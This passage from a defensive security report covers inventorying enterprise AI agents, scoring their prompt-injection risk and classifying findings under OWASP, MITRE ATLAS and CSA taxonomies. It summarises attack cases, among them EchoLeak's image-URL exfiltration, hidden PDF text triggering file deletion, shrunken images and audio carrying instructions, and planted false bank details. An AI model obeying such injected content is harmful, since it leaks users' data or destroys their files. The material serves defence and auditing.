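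The advice to either improve controls or reduce permissions is practical for a busy security team. But the adoption levels are based on who built an agent and what it can run, not what it reads. Microsoft 365 Copilot would probably count as AT1 or AT2, yet a stranger could have used the EchoLeak flaw to extract confidential material from it by sending one email. An organisation that used only the levels to decide what to check first could easily leave an assistant like this until last.

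### Finding the agents

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, notes that employees create agents in cloud platforms, internal systems, online business software and language-model services. No single review board sees all of these agents, so finding them all requires combining several kinds of record.

Procurement and identity records are the easiest place to start, because most companies already have them. Contracts and invoices show which AI products the company has bought, and the identity system lists accounts that belong to software. *AI Security Governance* (2026), a guide from the software-security company Mend.io, recommends that staff declare any AI whenever the company adopts a new tool. Procurement and identity records miss free tools and features that a supplier adds after the sale. NIST warns that AI embedded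 in existing systems can be hard to identify, especially in third-party products. An agent that uses an employee's login has no account of its own, so the identity system won't list it separately.

The list of permissions that employees have granted to applications is a quick way to find agents that can reach private data. When someone connects an outside agent to a company mailbox, the email service normally records the application, the employee and the type of access, such as reading or sending mail. The list misses agents that work in a browser where the user is already logged in, as Comet and Fellou did, because they don't need a separate permission. It also doesn't show whether an agent with access to a mailbox opens attachments.

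Network and API logs (records of programs calling other services) can reveal agents that nobody declared. *AI Security Governance* suggests watching outgoing traffic for calls to known AI services. NIST proposes sorting traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from ordinary automated software, internal traffic from AI, and outside traffic. It acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether outside traffic is human or automated. Monitoring outgoing traffic would miss a model running on an employee's laptop, as well as a cloud product that calls a model from its supplier's servers. Agents that share an API key may also appear in the logs as a single agent.

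Code repositories contain the best evidence of what an agent accepts. Searching them for the software libraries used to call models can lead to the code that opens a PDF, shrinks a picture or defines a payment tool. For agents built in-house, this code often answers questions that the other records leave open. However, the company won't have the source code of most products it buys, and an agent that an employee built without programming may have no code in the repository. Some of the code will also belong to abandoned experiments, so someone has to check which agents are running.

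Finally, the organisation can ask its staff. They know why an agent exists and may mention a spreadsheet or shared folder that no log connects to it. Some won't realise that a new button in familiar software starts an agent, and others will keep quiet if they expect the security team to take the tool away. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, said in June, "I think people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability." Staff will probably answer a declaration form more honestly if it offers help making an agent safe than if it threatens discipline.

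Comparing two of these searches also gives a rough idea of how many agents both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose network logs reveal 40 agents, staff declare 30, and 20 are on both lists. Staff have then declared half of the agents in the logs. If they have also declared half of all the company's agents, the total is

30 ÷ (20 ÷ 40) = 60.

If two independent searches find 40 and 30 agents, with 20 appearing on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The lists contain 50 different agents, so about ten are still missing. If the same agents tend to escape both searches, as one on an employee's own phone might, the number missing is higher.

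The results of a search like this go out of date quickly. Mend.io's guide calls staleness the biggest failure of AI inventories, because developers add tools faster than anyone updates the list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that some agents can also create sub-agents for part of a task. A monthly search might never catch these, so the main agent's entry should state whether it can create others and what access they receive.

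### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. If researchers find a flaw in a PDF parser, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that uses that parser. The joint advisory recommends consulting CISA's SBOM guidance when buying agents.

An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common machine-readable formats. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* describes a free OWASP tool that lists a model's components, data sources and dependencies in CycloneDX format.

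CycloneDX has a field for the format of the data a model takes in, such as text or images. SPDX has fields for whether a system acts without human involvement and whether it uses sensitive personal information.

The inputs a product accepts can differ from those its model can process. If a multimodal model sits behind a form that takes only typed questions, the model's entry overstates the agent's attack surface. A text-only model's entry understates it if the application runs OCR on files such as scanned invoices and passes the text to the model.

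A bill of materials also wouldn't normally show who can send files to the agent or what permissions the company has given it. The same components could run with access to one folder or to the whole drive. A bill of materials is most useful for the conversion step, because it can identify the extractor that turns a document into text. Li found that extractors differ in what they pick up, so the choice of extractor can determine whether an attack reaches the model. The inventory entry should link to the bill of materials and add what it leaves out.

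### A sample entry for an invoice agent

The entry below is for an invented company whose agent reads supplier invoices and prepares payments.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Identity | Its own service account, not an employee's login |
| Model | Rented multimodal model, exact version recorded, provider's safeguards on |
| Input types | Email text; PDF, Word and photo attachments; supplier records |
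| Who can supply them | Emails and attachments: anyone who has the address. Supplier records: three finance employees |
| Conversion steps | PDF: extracted text plus a picture of each page. Word: extracted text only. Photos: shrunk before the model receives them |
| Tools | Read mailbox, look up supplier, draft payment, email colleagues |
| Permissions | Can read one shared mailbox and the supplier records. Cannot release payments, change account numbers or email outsiders |
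| Memory | Keeps notes about each supplier for 90 days, partly based on their emails |
| Approvals | A finance employee releases each payment after seeing the account number on the invoice and the one on file |
| Logs | Original files, extracted text, pictures sent to the model, tool calls and approvals. The agent cannot edit them |
| Last test | 3 November 2026: hidden text in PDFs and changed account numbers. Photos and memory not tested |

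The company can spot several problems from this entry before anyone attacks the agent. Word files reach the model only as text, so if a supplier's invoice shows its account number in an embedded picture, the model won't receive the number. Photos are shrunk before they reach the model, so an employee who opens the original may not see what the model received, and nobody has tested this. A false statement in one email could also stay in the agent's memory and influence how it handles a later invoice from the same supplier.

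"Who can supply them" is probably the most useful field, and none of the public guidance described above specifically recommends it. Without it, an invoice from a regular supplier and one from a stranger both appear as "PDF". In this case, the company has to assume any attachment may be malicious, because the agent's address is on the company's website and every supplier has it.

The conversion steps are hard to fill in from product documentation alone. They can change with the file's type or length, as they do in the Claude app. The owner can check them by sending the agent harmless sample files and comparing each file with the model's input in the logs. If a bought product doesn't provide those logs, the entry should say "unknown" and the company should ask the supplier. A guess would be worse, because someone might rely on it when choosing a defence.

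Logging the original files makes it possible to investigate a fraud. If the company kept only the agent's summaries, an investigator couldn't tell whether an invoice had contained hidden text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise denying agents access to their own logs and having a person approve any request to delete them. They also warn that logs of long tasks can become very large and repetitive, so the company would have to decide how long to keep the page images.

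A test result applies only to the setup the company tested. If the company adds or changes a model, extractor or tool, it should treat the "last test" field as out of date, even if the agent looks the same to its users. The advisory similarly recommends testing agents with different tools, models and levels of access.

The advisory sets a stricter condition first, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can only draft payments is easier to justify under that rule than one that can release them, but a cautious reader could argue that neither qualifies.

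### Deciding which agents to check first

A company with 60 agents can't test them all in the same week, so it has to choose which to test first. The usual approach, described on NIST's *Govern* page, is to multiply the likelihood of harm by its impact. For injected instructions, the likelihood depends largely on who can supply content that the agent processes, and the impact depends on what data the agent can reach and what it can do.

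One simple way to apply this is to score each agent from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- Untrusted input (U): 0 if only trained employees can type requests, 1 if it reads content from colleagues, 2 if it reads content from known outside companies, 3 if anyone can send it something
- Sensitive data (D): 0 for public information, 1 for routine internal documents, 2 for confidential business information, 3 for passwords, payroll or health records
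- Power to act (P): 0 if it can only answer its user, 1 if it can make changes that are easy to undo, 2 if it can take serious actions with a person's approval, 3 if it can take them alone

The score is U × (D + P), with a maximum of 18.

| Agent | U | D | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday-policy assistant that takes typed questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inbox summariser | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
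| Payroll agent that reads only personnel records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Invoice agent in the sample entry | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Browser agent logged in to an employee's accounts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The company can also use the score to see which changes would reduce risk. Accepting invoices only through a website where registered suppliers log in would lower the invoice agent's score from 12 to 8. Letting the agent release payments without approval would raise it from 12 to 15.

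These scores rank the agents only roughly, so a 12 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 6. The inbox summariser and the payroll agent have the same score for different reasons. A stranger can easily reach the summariser, but it can only mislead its reader. The payroll agent could do far more damage, but an attacker would first have to get something into the personnel records. An agent with a score of zero can still be unsafe, because its model can make mistakes and employees can misuse it.

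A zero for power to act needs particular care, because an agent whose answers can load outside images may have more power than its list of tools suggests. In EchoLeak, Copilot could leak data through such an answer without sending an email.

The most common scoring mistake will probably involve agents that receive content from other agents. The joint advisory describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, before launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

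Each agent should have an input score at least as high as that of any agent it takes content from. If a payment agent reads only drafts from the invoice agent, its input score is still 3, because a stranger's words can reach it through those drafts. The compromised tool also shows why a company should score an agent's whole workflow, not just the part that looks important.

When two agents have similar scores, it is worth separately comparing how easily their actions can be reversed. The advisory recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A misfiled invoice is easy to move back, but money transferred to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within minutes.

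### How complete real inventories are

The best independent evidence on AI inventories comes from the US government, because auditors can inspect its inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined what 20 agencies reported for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five gave comprehensive information for every use case. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was still in development, and two listed uses that later turned out not to be AI.

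Those inventories predate most LLM agents, and agencies have since had time to improve, but they have also had much more to record. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, with generative AI uses rising from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. But if the figures are right, an inventory that was complete in 2023 and never updated would have covered at most about half of the uses in 2024.

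Not every agency has met its legal duty to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published none from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's report on a 2026 GAO audit. Its first, released in March 2026, listed seven use cases, all in early development. ExecutiveGov reports that the SBA had an internal inventory in 2024 but didn't publish it, which the agency blamed on missing documentation and staff turnover. That year, Senator Joni Ernst asked why the SBA hadn't reported certain uses even though it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud. GAO recommended written procedures and clear responsibility for reporting, and the SBA agreed. The same measures would help a company whose only expert on an agent is about to leave.

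Companies rarely open their inventories to outside auditors, so most figures about them come from surveys. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* presents a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Zenity sells products for governing agents, and the range is too wide to distinguish one employee's experiment from a serious loss of control. Respondents could also count only the unsanctioned agents they knew about. VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* cites another survey, in which 62% of security leaders said they couldn't tell where their organisation was using language models. That figure is about models rather than agents, but an organisation that can't locate its models is unlikely to know which of them process attachments from unknown senders.

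## Classifying findings with OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and Cloud Security Alliance categories

An organisation that finds a weakness in one of its agents has to record it in words other people can search for. If one team writes "white text in PDF" and another writes "prompt injection", a search for either term will miss the other team's entry. A taxonomy gives both teams the same names. OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) all publish taxonomies for AI systems, but they classify different things, so one finding may need a category from each.

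The EchoLeak flaw, for example, let a stranger's email extract confidential material from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Under OWASP's categories, the main risk is prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS breaks the attack into steps, from writing the email to getting the data out. Cloud Security Alliance publications help a company work out which part of its system is exposed, how to test it and what protection to add.

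### OWASP's two lists of risks

OWASP's best-known AI publication is a ranked list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in early August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order, which differs considerably from the 2025 edition's.

| 2026 position | Risk | 2025 position |
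|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Excessive agency means an application has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Its rise to third place fits the cases in this field, where permissions often determined whether an injection led to a bad summary or a theft. It also fits the new edition's advice. According to Cyber Security News, the project's leaders want developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the rest of the application to limit the damage.

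Because the numbering has changed, a finding recorded only by number is ambiguous. Number 6 was excessive agency in 2025 and is now unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up an application's costs or exhaust its resources. A record should therefore include the edition as well as the number.

Prompt injection has kept its place on OWASP's list, but OWASP now describes it more broadly. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* notes a wider definition of the attack surface, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the entry covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video. The 2025 edition had already warned about images. Under the broader wording, a sound played near a phone clearly belongs in the same category as white text in a PDF, but the category alone no longer indicates which kind of attack occurred.

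In December 2025 OWASP also published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its categories are:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way
- identity and privilege abuse, which concerns the accounts and access an agent works with
- supply chain weaknesses in the outside components an agent depends on
- unexpected code execution, in which an agent runs code that nobody meant it to run
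- poisoning of an agent's memory or context with false or malicious content
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected systems
- exploitation of the trust that people place in an agent
- rogue agents, which depart from their intended behaviour

An injection that redirects an agent falls under agent goal hijack. The other categories help describe what happened next. For example, when hidden text in a phishing email makes an assistant vouch for the message, the attacker is exploiting the user's trust in the assistant. When one agent passes an injection to another as if it were an instruction, as in the tests with three connected CaMeL agents, the weakness is in how the agents communicate.

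The 2026 LLM list includes links to the agentic list, to MITRE's catalogue and to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. These links only connect categories, so someone still has to decide which category a finding belongs in. OWASP sometimes does this itself. According to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026*, an OWASP report from April assigned eight incidents to categories on both the LLM and agentic lists. It used the 2025 LLM list, so anyone who combines those labels with newer ones has to convert them first.

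### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is an unranked catalogue of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, getting data out of a system is a tactic, and making an agent email the data to a stranger is a technique. Each technique has a code, and a number after the dot marks a narrower version of the technique. The four techniques below, from the July 2026 data file of MITRE ATLAS (2026), cover much of what happens in attacks through content.

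| Code | Name | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Gets instructions to the model through separate content, such as text or multimedia from a website | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0068 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hides or disguises the instructions from people or filters | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0077 | LLM Response Rendering | Gets private data out when an application displays the model's answer, for example by loading an image | Demonstrated |
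| AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets private data out through one of the agent's tools, such as email | Realized |

The last column shows how much evidence there is that anyone has used the technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced these ratings in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The ratings don't measure how often a technique works or how much harm it does.

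ATLAS ratings are also easy to misread. ATLAS rates the general entry for prompt injection, AML.T0051, and direct injection as "realized", but indirect injection only as "demonstrated". A security team that labels a hidden instruction in a PDF with just the general code would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The "realized" rating for AML.T0086 also needs care, because the technique includes malicious tools. In one of MITRE's case studies, an attacker published a software package that imitated an official connector for Postmark, an email service. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released an update that secretly sent them a copy of every email. This theft may well be the reason for the rating, but it didn't require a model to follow an injected instruction.

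### Exercises and incidents

MITRE labels each case study as either an exercise, usually by researchers, or an incident. Of the 48 cases numbered 20 to 67, 36 are exercises and 12 are incidents. Only two of the incidents involved a prompt injection, and neither injection is known to have worked. One was in prototype malware containing text aimed at AI malware detectors. The text had no effect on the models researchers tried. The other was in a tampered version of Amazon's Q coding extension, with instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

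This agrees with the field evidence from web pages and emails, where security companies have found many attempts but no confirmed victims. Indirect injection deserves the higher rating of "realized" if attempts count as use, since criminals have certainly put hidden instructions in emails. If MITRE requires proof that an agent obeyed, "demonstrated" is still right.

MITRE's labels can be wrong too. In one case, a researcher typed requests straight into an exposed control panel for the personal assistant ClawdBot. MITRE describes this as prompting the assistant "directly" but gives the step the code for indirect injection. This looks like a slip, but anyone who counts cases by code would count it as an attack through content.

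A shared set of techniques can be used to test defences as well as to label past cases. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes work on software that imitates attacks so that defenders can practise against them. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and testers can choose which model to run. Two companies that ran the same scenario could compare results more fairly than if each had invented its own test.

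### CSA's threats, tests and controls

CSA doesn't have a single list comparable to OWASP's. Three of its official publications are relevant to agents, and their categories shouldn't be mixed up.

MAESTRO, from February 2025, lists threats and divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem in which agents interact. A company asks what could go wrong in each layer of its own system, and then how a problem in one layer could spread to another. For the agent that reads supplier invoices, the data layer would include the stored emails and supplier records. The framework layer would include the software that extracts text from a PDF and passes the model's tool calls to the payment system.

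The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, from May 2025, describes tests for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It groups the tests into 12 categories, such as manipulating an agent's goals and instructions, poisoning its knowledge base, or getting it to act without the person who is supposed to check it. Each category describes attacks to try. An agent can pass every test in a category and still have the weakness, because another attacker may try something different.

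The *AI Controls Matrix*, from July 2025, lists controls, which are measures an organisation should have in place. Its first version has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including identity and access management, logging and monitoring, and application and interface security. It is the most useful of the three for an auditor, who needs to know whether a protection exists, but the least useful for describing an attack, because attacks and controls do not always match one to one.

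CSA Labs also publishes AI-assisted research notes. Readers can find useful cases in them, but the notes don't define official CSA categories, so a label that appears only in one of them shouldn't be recorded as a CSA category.

### Five findings in three schemes

The table below classifies one published case for each of five types of input. MITRE assigned the ATLAS codes marked "official", and the table shows only some of the codes it assigned to those cases. All other entries are unofficial judgements, based on comparing the facts of each case with the category descriptions. The OWASP column gives risks from the LLM list, then from the agentic list. The CSA column gives a MAESTRO layer, then a red-team test category.

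| Finding | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF: a document made Claude's computer-use agent delete a user's files | Prompt injection, excessive agency; agent goal hijack, unexpected code execution | Official: T0068, T0093, T0101 | Agent frameworks; critical system interaction |
| Image: a shrunken picture made Gemini's command-line program email out calendar data | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency; agent goal hijack, tool misuse | Unofficial: T0051.001, T0068, T0086 | Agent frameworks; checker out of the loop |
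| Screenshot: faint text made Comet send out the user's email address | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure; agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse | Unofficial: T0051.001, T0068, T0078, T0086 | Agent frameworks; authorisation and control hijacking |
| Email: EchoLeak made Copilot leak confidential material | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling; agent goal hijack | Official: T0051.002, T0068, T0077, T0093 | Data operations; knowledge base poisoning |
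| Audio: a nearby sound made a Doubao phone share the user's location | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency; agent goal hijack, tool misuse | Unofficial: T0041, T0051.001, T0068, T0086 | Agent frameworks; goal and instruction manipulation |

In an October 2024 exercise by the security company HiddenLayer, a user asked Claude to work with a PDF, and Claude followed an instruction in the file to run a destructive command. MITRE includes T0093, which covers getting instructions into a victim's system through something open to outsiders, because the PDF could have arrived by email or through a shared folder. T0101 covers the destruction of data through an agent's tools. OWASP's excessive agency category fits because an agent that only has to read a document doesn't need the power to delete everything on the computer.

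In the image case, the calendar data left through Zapier, a tool, so T0086 applies and T0077 does not. The CSA category "checker out of the loop" covers failures to involve the person or system meant to supervise the agent. It applies here because the program's settings had approved every Zapier action in advance. A company that used only the category for goal manipulation might focus on filtering images and leave those settings unchanged.

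Comet's entry includes T0078, a technique for attacks that reach an AI system when a user or agent visits a web page. The category "Identity and privilege abuse" is less certain. The attack relied on Comet's access to an account the user was already logged in to, not on a stolen password. Someone who reserves that category for stolen or forged identities could reasonably leave it out.

MITRE ATLAS describes EchoLeak in 12 steps and classifies its injection as "triggered" (T0051.002) rather than "indirect" (T0051.001), apparently because the email lay unused until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it. The label is surprising because many indirect injections also wait for a user to do something, and most people would call EchoLeak an indirect injection. A search of ATLAS for T0051.001 alone would miss one of the best-known attacks through content.

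The way the data left also explains two of EchoLeak's other labels. Copilot wrote an answer containing the address of an image, with the confidential material inside the address, and didn't use a tool to send anything. When the user's application tried to load the image, the request went through a Microsoft Teams service that the security rules allowed, and that service contacted the attacker's server. This method is T0077, and it is also why the row includes OWASP's "improper output handling". MAESTRO's data layer fits because the email entered the store of material that Copilot searches.

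Audio attacks fit these categories least well. In ATLAS, a direct injection comes from a user of the model, and an indirect injection arrives through a separate data channel. The bystander in the phone attack isn't the user, but the sound enters through the same microphone as the user's voice. Indirect injection is the better choice because the victim is someone other than the attacker. T0041, which covers access to the physical environment around a system, also applies because the attacker had to get a sound close to the phone.

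The table has no column for the *AI Controls Matrix* because all five cases would fall under much the same domains. Application and interface security covers how the agent handles its inputs, and identity and access management covers what it is allowed to access.

### Where the type of input disappears

Prompt injection, agent goal hijack and T0068 appear in every row, and four of the five cases fall into the same MAESTRO layer, so without the first column a reader could not reliably tell which row was which. The categories are correct, but they leave out the detail that determines which defence would help. For example, comparing a PDF's text layer with an image of the page would not protect a phone that picks up two voices.

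The ATLAS obfuscation code covers a wide range of techniques, including small type, text in the same colour as the background, instructions in an image's pixels, and information stored alongside a sound file. MITRE applied it to the HiddenLayer case because the researchers had encoded the command, and to EchoLeak because the email read like ordinary business correspondence. A search for hidden text would not have flagged the email's wording.

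Some ATLAS descriptions mention input types. T0093 includes instructions in images, screenshots and invoices, but it describes them as reaching the system through OCR. Many current models process images directly, without OCR, so the description doesn't quite match how they work. None of case studies 20 to 67 involves an instruction hidden in a picture or a recording, so there is no official example to follow when classifying either.

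Perturbations are harder still to classify. An altered recording that makes a model misuse its tools is a prompt injection by effect, but it contains no words, and attackers prepare it with methods they have long used against image classifiers. ATLAS lists crafting such data as a technique (AML.T0043), but its advice on removing perturbations, by compressing or denoising the input, appears under a measure for "predictive AI" (systems that sort or score things). A team that looked only for advice on language models could miss it.

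Some harmful inputs contain no instructions. In Li's spreadsheet, the model read a stored figure of 1,000,000 while the manager saw $1,000, so "prompt injection" would be the wrong label. A closer match in ATLAS is AML.T0099, which covers planting false or misleading information in a source that an agent's tool reads, but MITRE rates it only "feasible". In a 2024 exercise, the security company Zenity combined false data with an injection. It emailed false bank details to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user, with instructions that made Copilot rely on that email alone. If the user had asked for a supplier's account number, Copilot would have given the attacker's. A company that recorded this attack only as prompt injection might test its filters but not think to check account numbers against its supplier records.

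Since none of the three schemes reliably records these details, the organisation has to add them. For each finding, it should note:

- the type of input, and who could supply it
- what a person would have seen or heard
- the conversion step after which the model could read the instruction
- the action that followed, if any
- whether this happened in a test, in an attempted attack or in an attack that succeeded
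- the edition of each scheme, and whether its publisher or someone else chose the category

The first three can refer to the agent's inventory entry, which already lists its inputs and conversion steps. For the Gemini case, the record would list a user-supplied picture that looked harmless at full size, the words that appeared when the program shrank it, and the calendar data that researchers then extracted in a test. These three lines are much more useful to an engineer than another code.

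### The same label for a cheat and a trap

The record should also state the intent behind hidden instructions, because the technique codes don't show it. Some researchers hid requests for good reviews in their papers, and the ICML organisers hid a trap for reviewers. Both groups concealed instructions to a language model in a PDF, so the codes for indirect injection (T0051.001) and obfuscation (T0068) fit both cases equally well.

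ATLAS describes techniques as things that an "adversary" does, which is an odd word for a conference enforcing its own rules. But the chatbots that reviewers used couldn't tell the difference, and neither could a scanner. Suppose someone searched all the papers submitted to ICML 2026 for hidden instructions and reported every match as an attack. The 497 papers that the organisers rejected were about 2% of submissions, so there were roughly

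497 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 25,000

submissions, and each would count as an attack. Lin's search of arXiv found 18 papers with requests from authors. The technique labels would be accurate in both sets, but a chart that combined them would show an enormous wave of cheating that never took place.

Intent can be hard to establish. The plaintiff in the Connecticut case called the hidden text an audit, and the judge didn't believe it. A record should therefore include who planted the text, what they said about it and whom it would have benefited, rather than just "malicious" or "harmless". If nobody knows who planted it, as with many web pages, the record should list the source as unknown.

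Neither of ATLAS's two types of case study, exercise and incident, fits the ICML trap. It wasn't an exercise, because reviewers lost their papers over it, and calling it an incident would suggest that someone had attacked the conference.

### Why prompt injection is still ranked first

Classification matters most when someone counts the results, as OWASP did for its 2026 list. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail to classify, and the other 14% or so were left out. The project then combined the incident data with a vote by practitioners, weighting the vote at roughly 75% and the incidents at 25%.

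The two sources disagreed about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners put it first even though there were relatively few recorded cases. With these weights, a risk can come first with hardly any incidents. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for votes (v) and another for incidents (i), and its total is

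0.75v + 0.25i.

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents scores 0.75. A second risk with the most incidents and a vote score of v scores 0.75v + 0.25, which is higher only if v is above two-thirds. If votes and incidents had equal weight, the second risk would rank higher with any votes at all. OWASP may have combined the figures differently, but the example shows that the weights can change which risk ranks higher. The vote could have put prompt injection first even if it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

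The ranking could still be right. Companies have only recently given many agents access to email and payments, so past incidents may understate the risk. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that prompt injection remains at the top because instructions and data share one channel, so defences reduce the probability of an attack but don't eliminate it. A low incident count doesn't refute this argument, which is about how the technology works. However, news coverage may influence the practitioners who vote on the ranking, and many of them work for companies that sell protection.

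According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that there are few incidents because organisations take prompt injection seriously and block most attacks. On this view, incidents would rise if organisations relaxed their defences.

Good defences can certainly lower the number of incidents. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. If real attackers made the same attempts against the model with and without safeguards, the protected version would have about a tenth as many incidents. But these results don't show that defences are the main reason the number is low.

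MITRE's recent case studies also count against OWASP's argument, because they include no attacks through images, audio or video. Invicti calls hidden instructions in these inputs a "mostly undefended" way in, so if defences were the main thing keeping incidents down, attacks through them should be more common than attacks through text. This is weak evidence, since MITRE selects its cases and doesn't try to count every attack, but it suggests that few criminals are trying these methods yet or that nobody notices when they do.

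A different explanation is that a vulnerability database records flaws in products, and a company may not accept that a prompt injection is a flaw in its product. Google took this position on the Gemini picture attack. Researchers from Pillar Security showed that hidden characters in a settings file could make coding assistants write unsafe code. According to MITRE's account, the maker of the Cursor assistant replied that users were responsible for the risk. GitHub added a warning about hidden text. Responses like Cursor's could keep even an effective attack out of a vulnerability database.

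Databases of harm have the opposite weakness, because they depend on someone noticing the cause. A fraud that began with a hijacked agent can look like any other fraud. An investigator who finds that an agent leaked customer records might classify the case as sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's list, without discovering the injection that caused the leak.

The number of recorded incidents is roughly

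attempts × share that succeed × share that someone recognises and records.

If 1% of 10,000 attempted attacks succeed and investigators recognise every success, the database gains 100 incidents. If 10% succeed and investigators recognise one success in ten, it also gains 100, even though defences are much weaker and 1,000 attacks have worked. The count would also be 100 if there were only 1,000 attempts, 10% succeeded and investigators recognised every success.

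OWASP's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, companies that run agents would have to publish how many injections they blocked and how many got through, for each type of input. They would also need to check a random sample of agent logs for unreported attacks. Many blocked attempts and very few missed ones would support the defence effect. If there were few attempts of any kind, the low count would mostly reflect a lack of attackers, and it could rise quickly once criminals found a profitable version of the attack.
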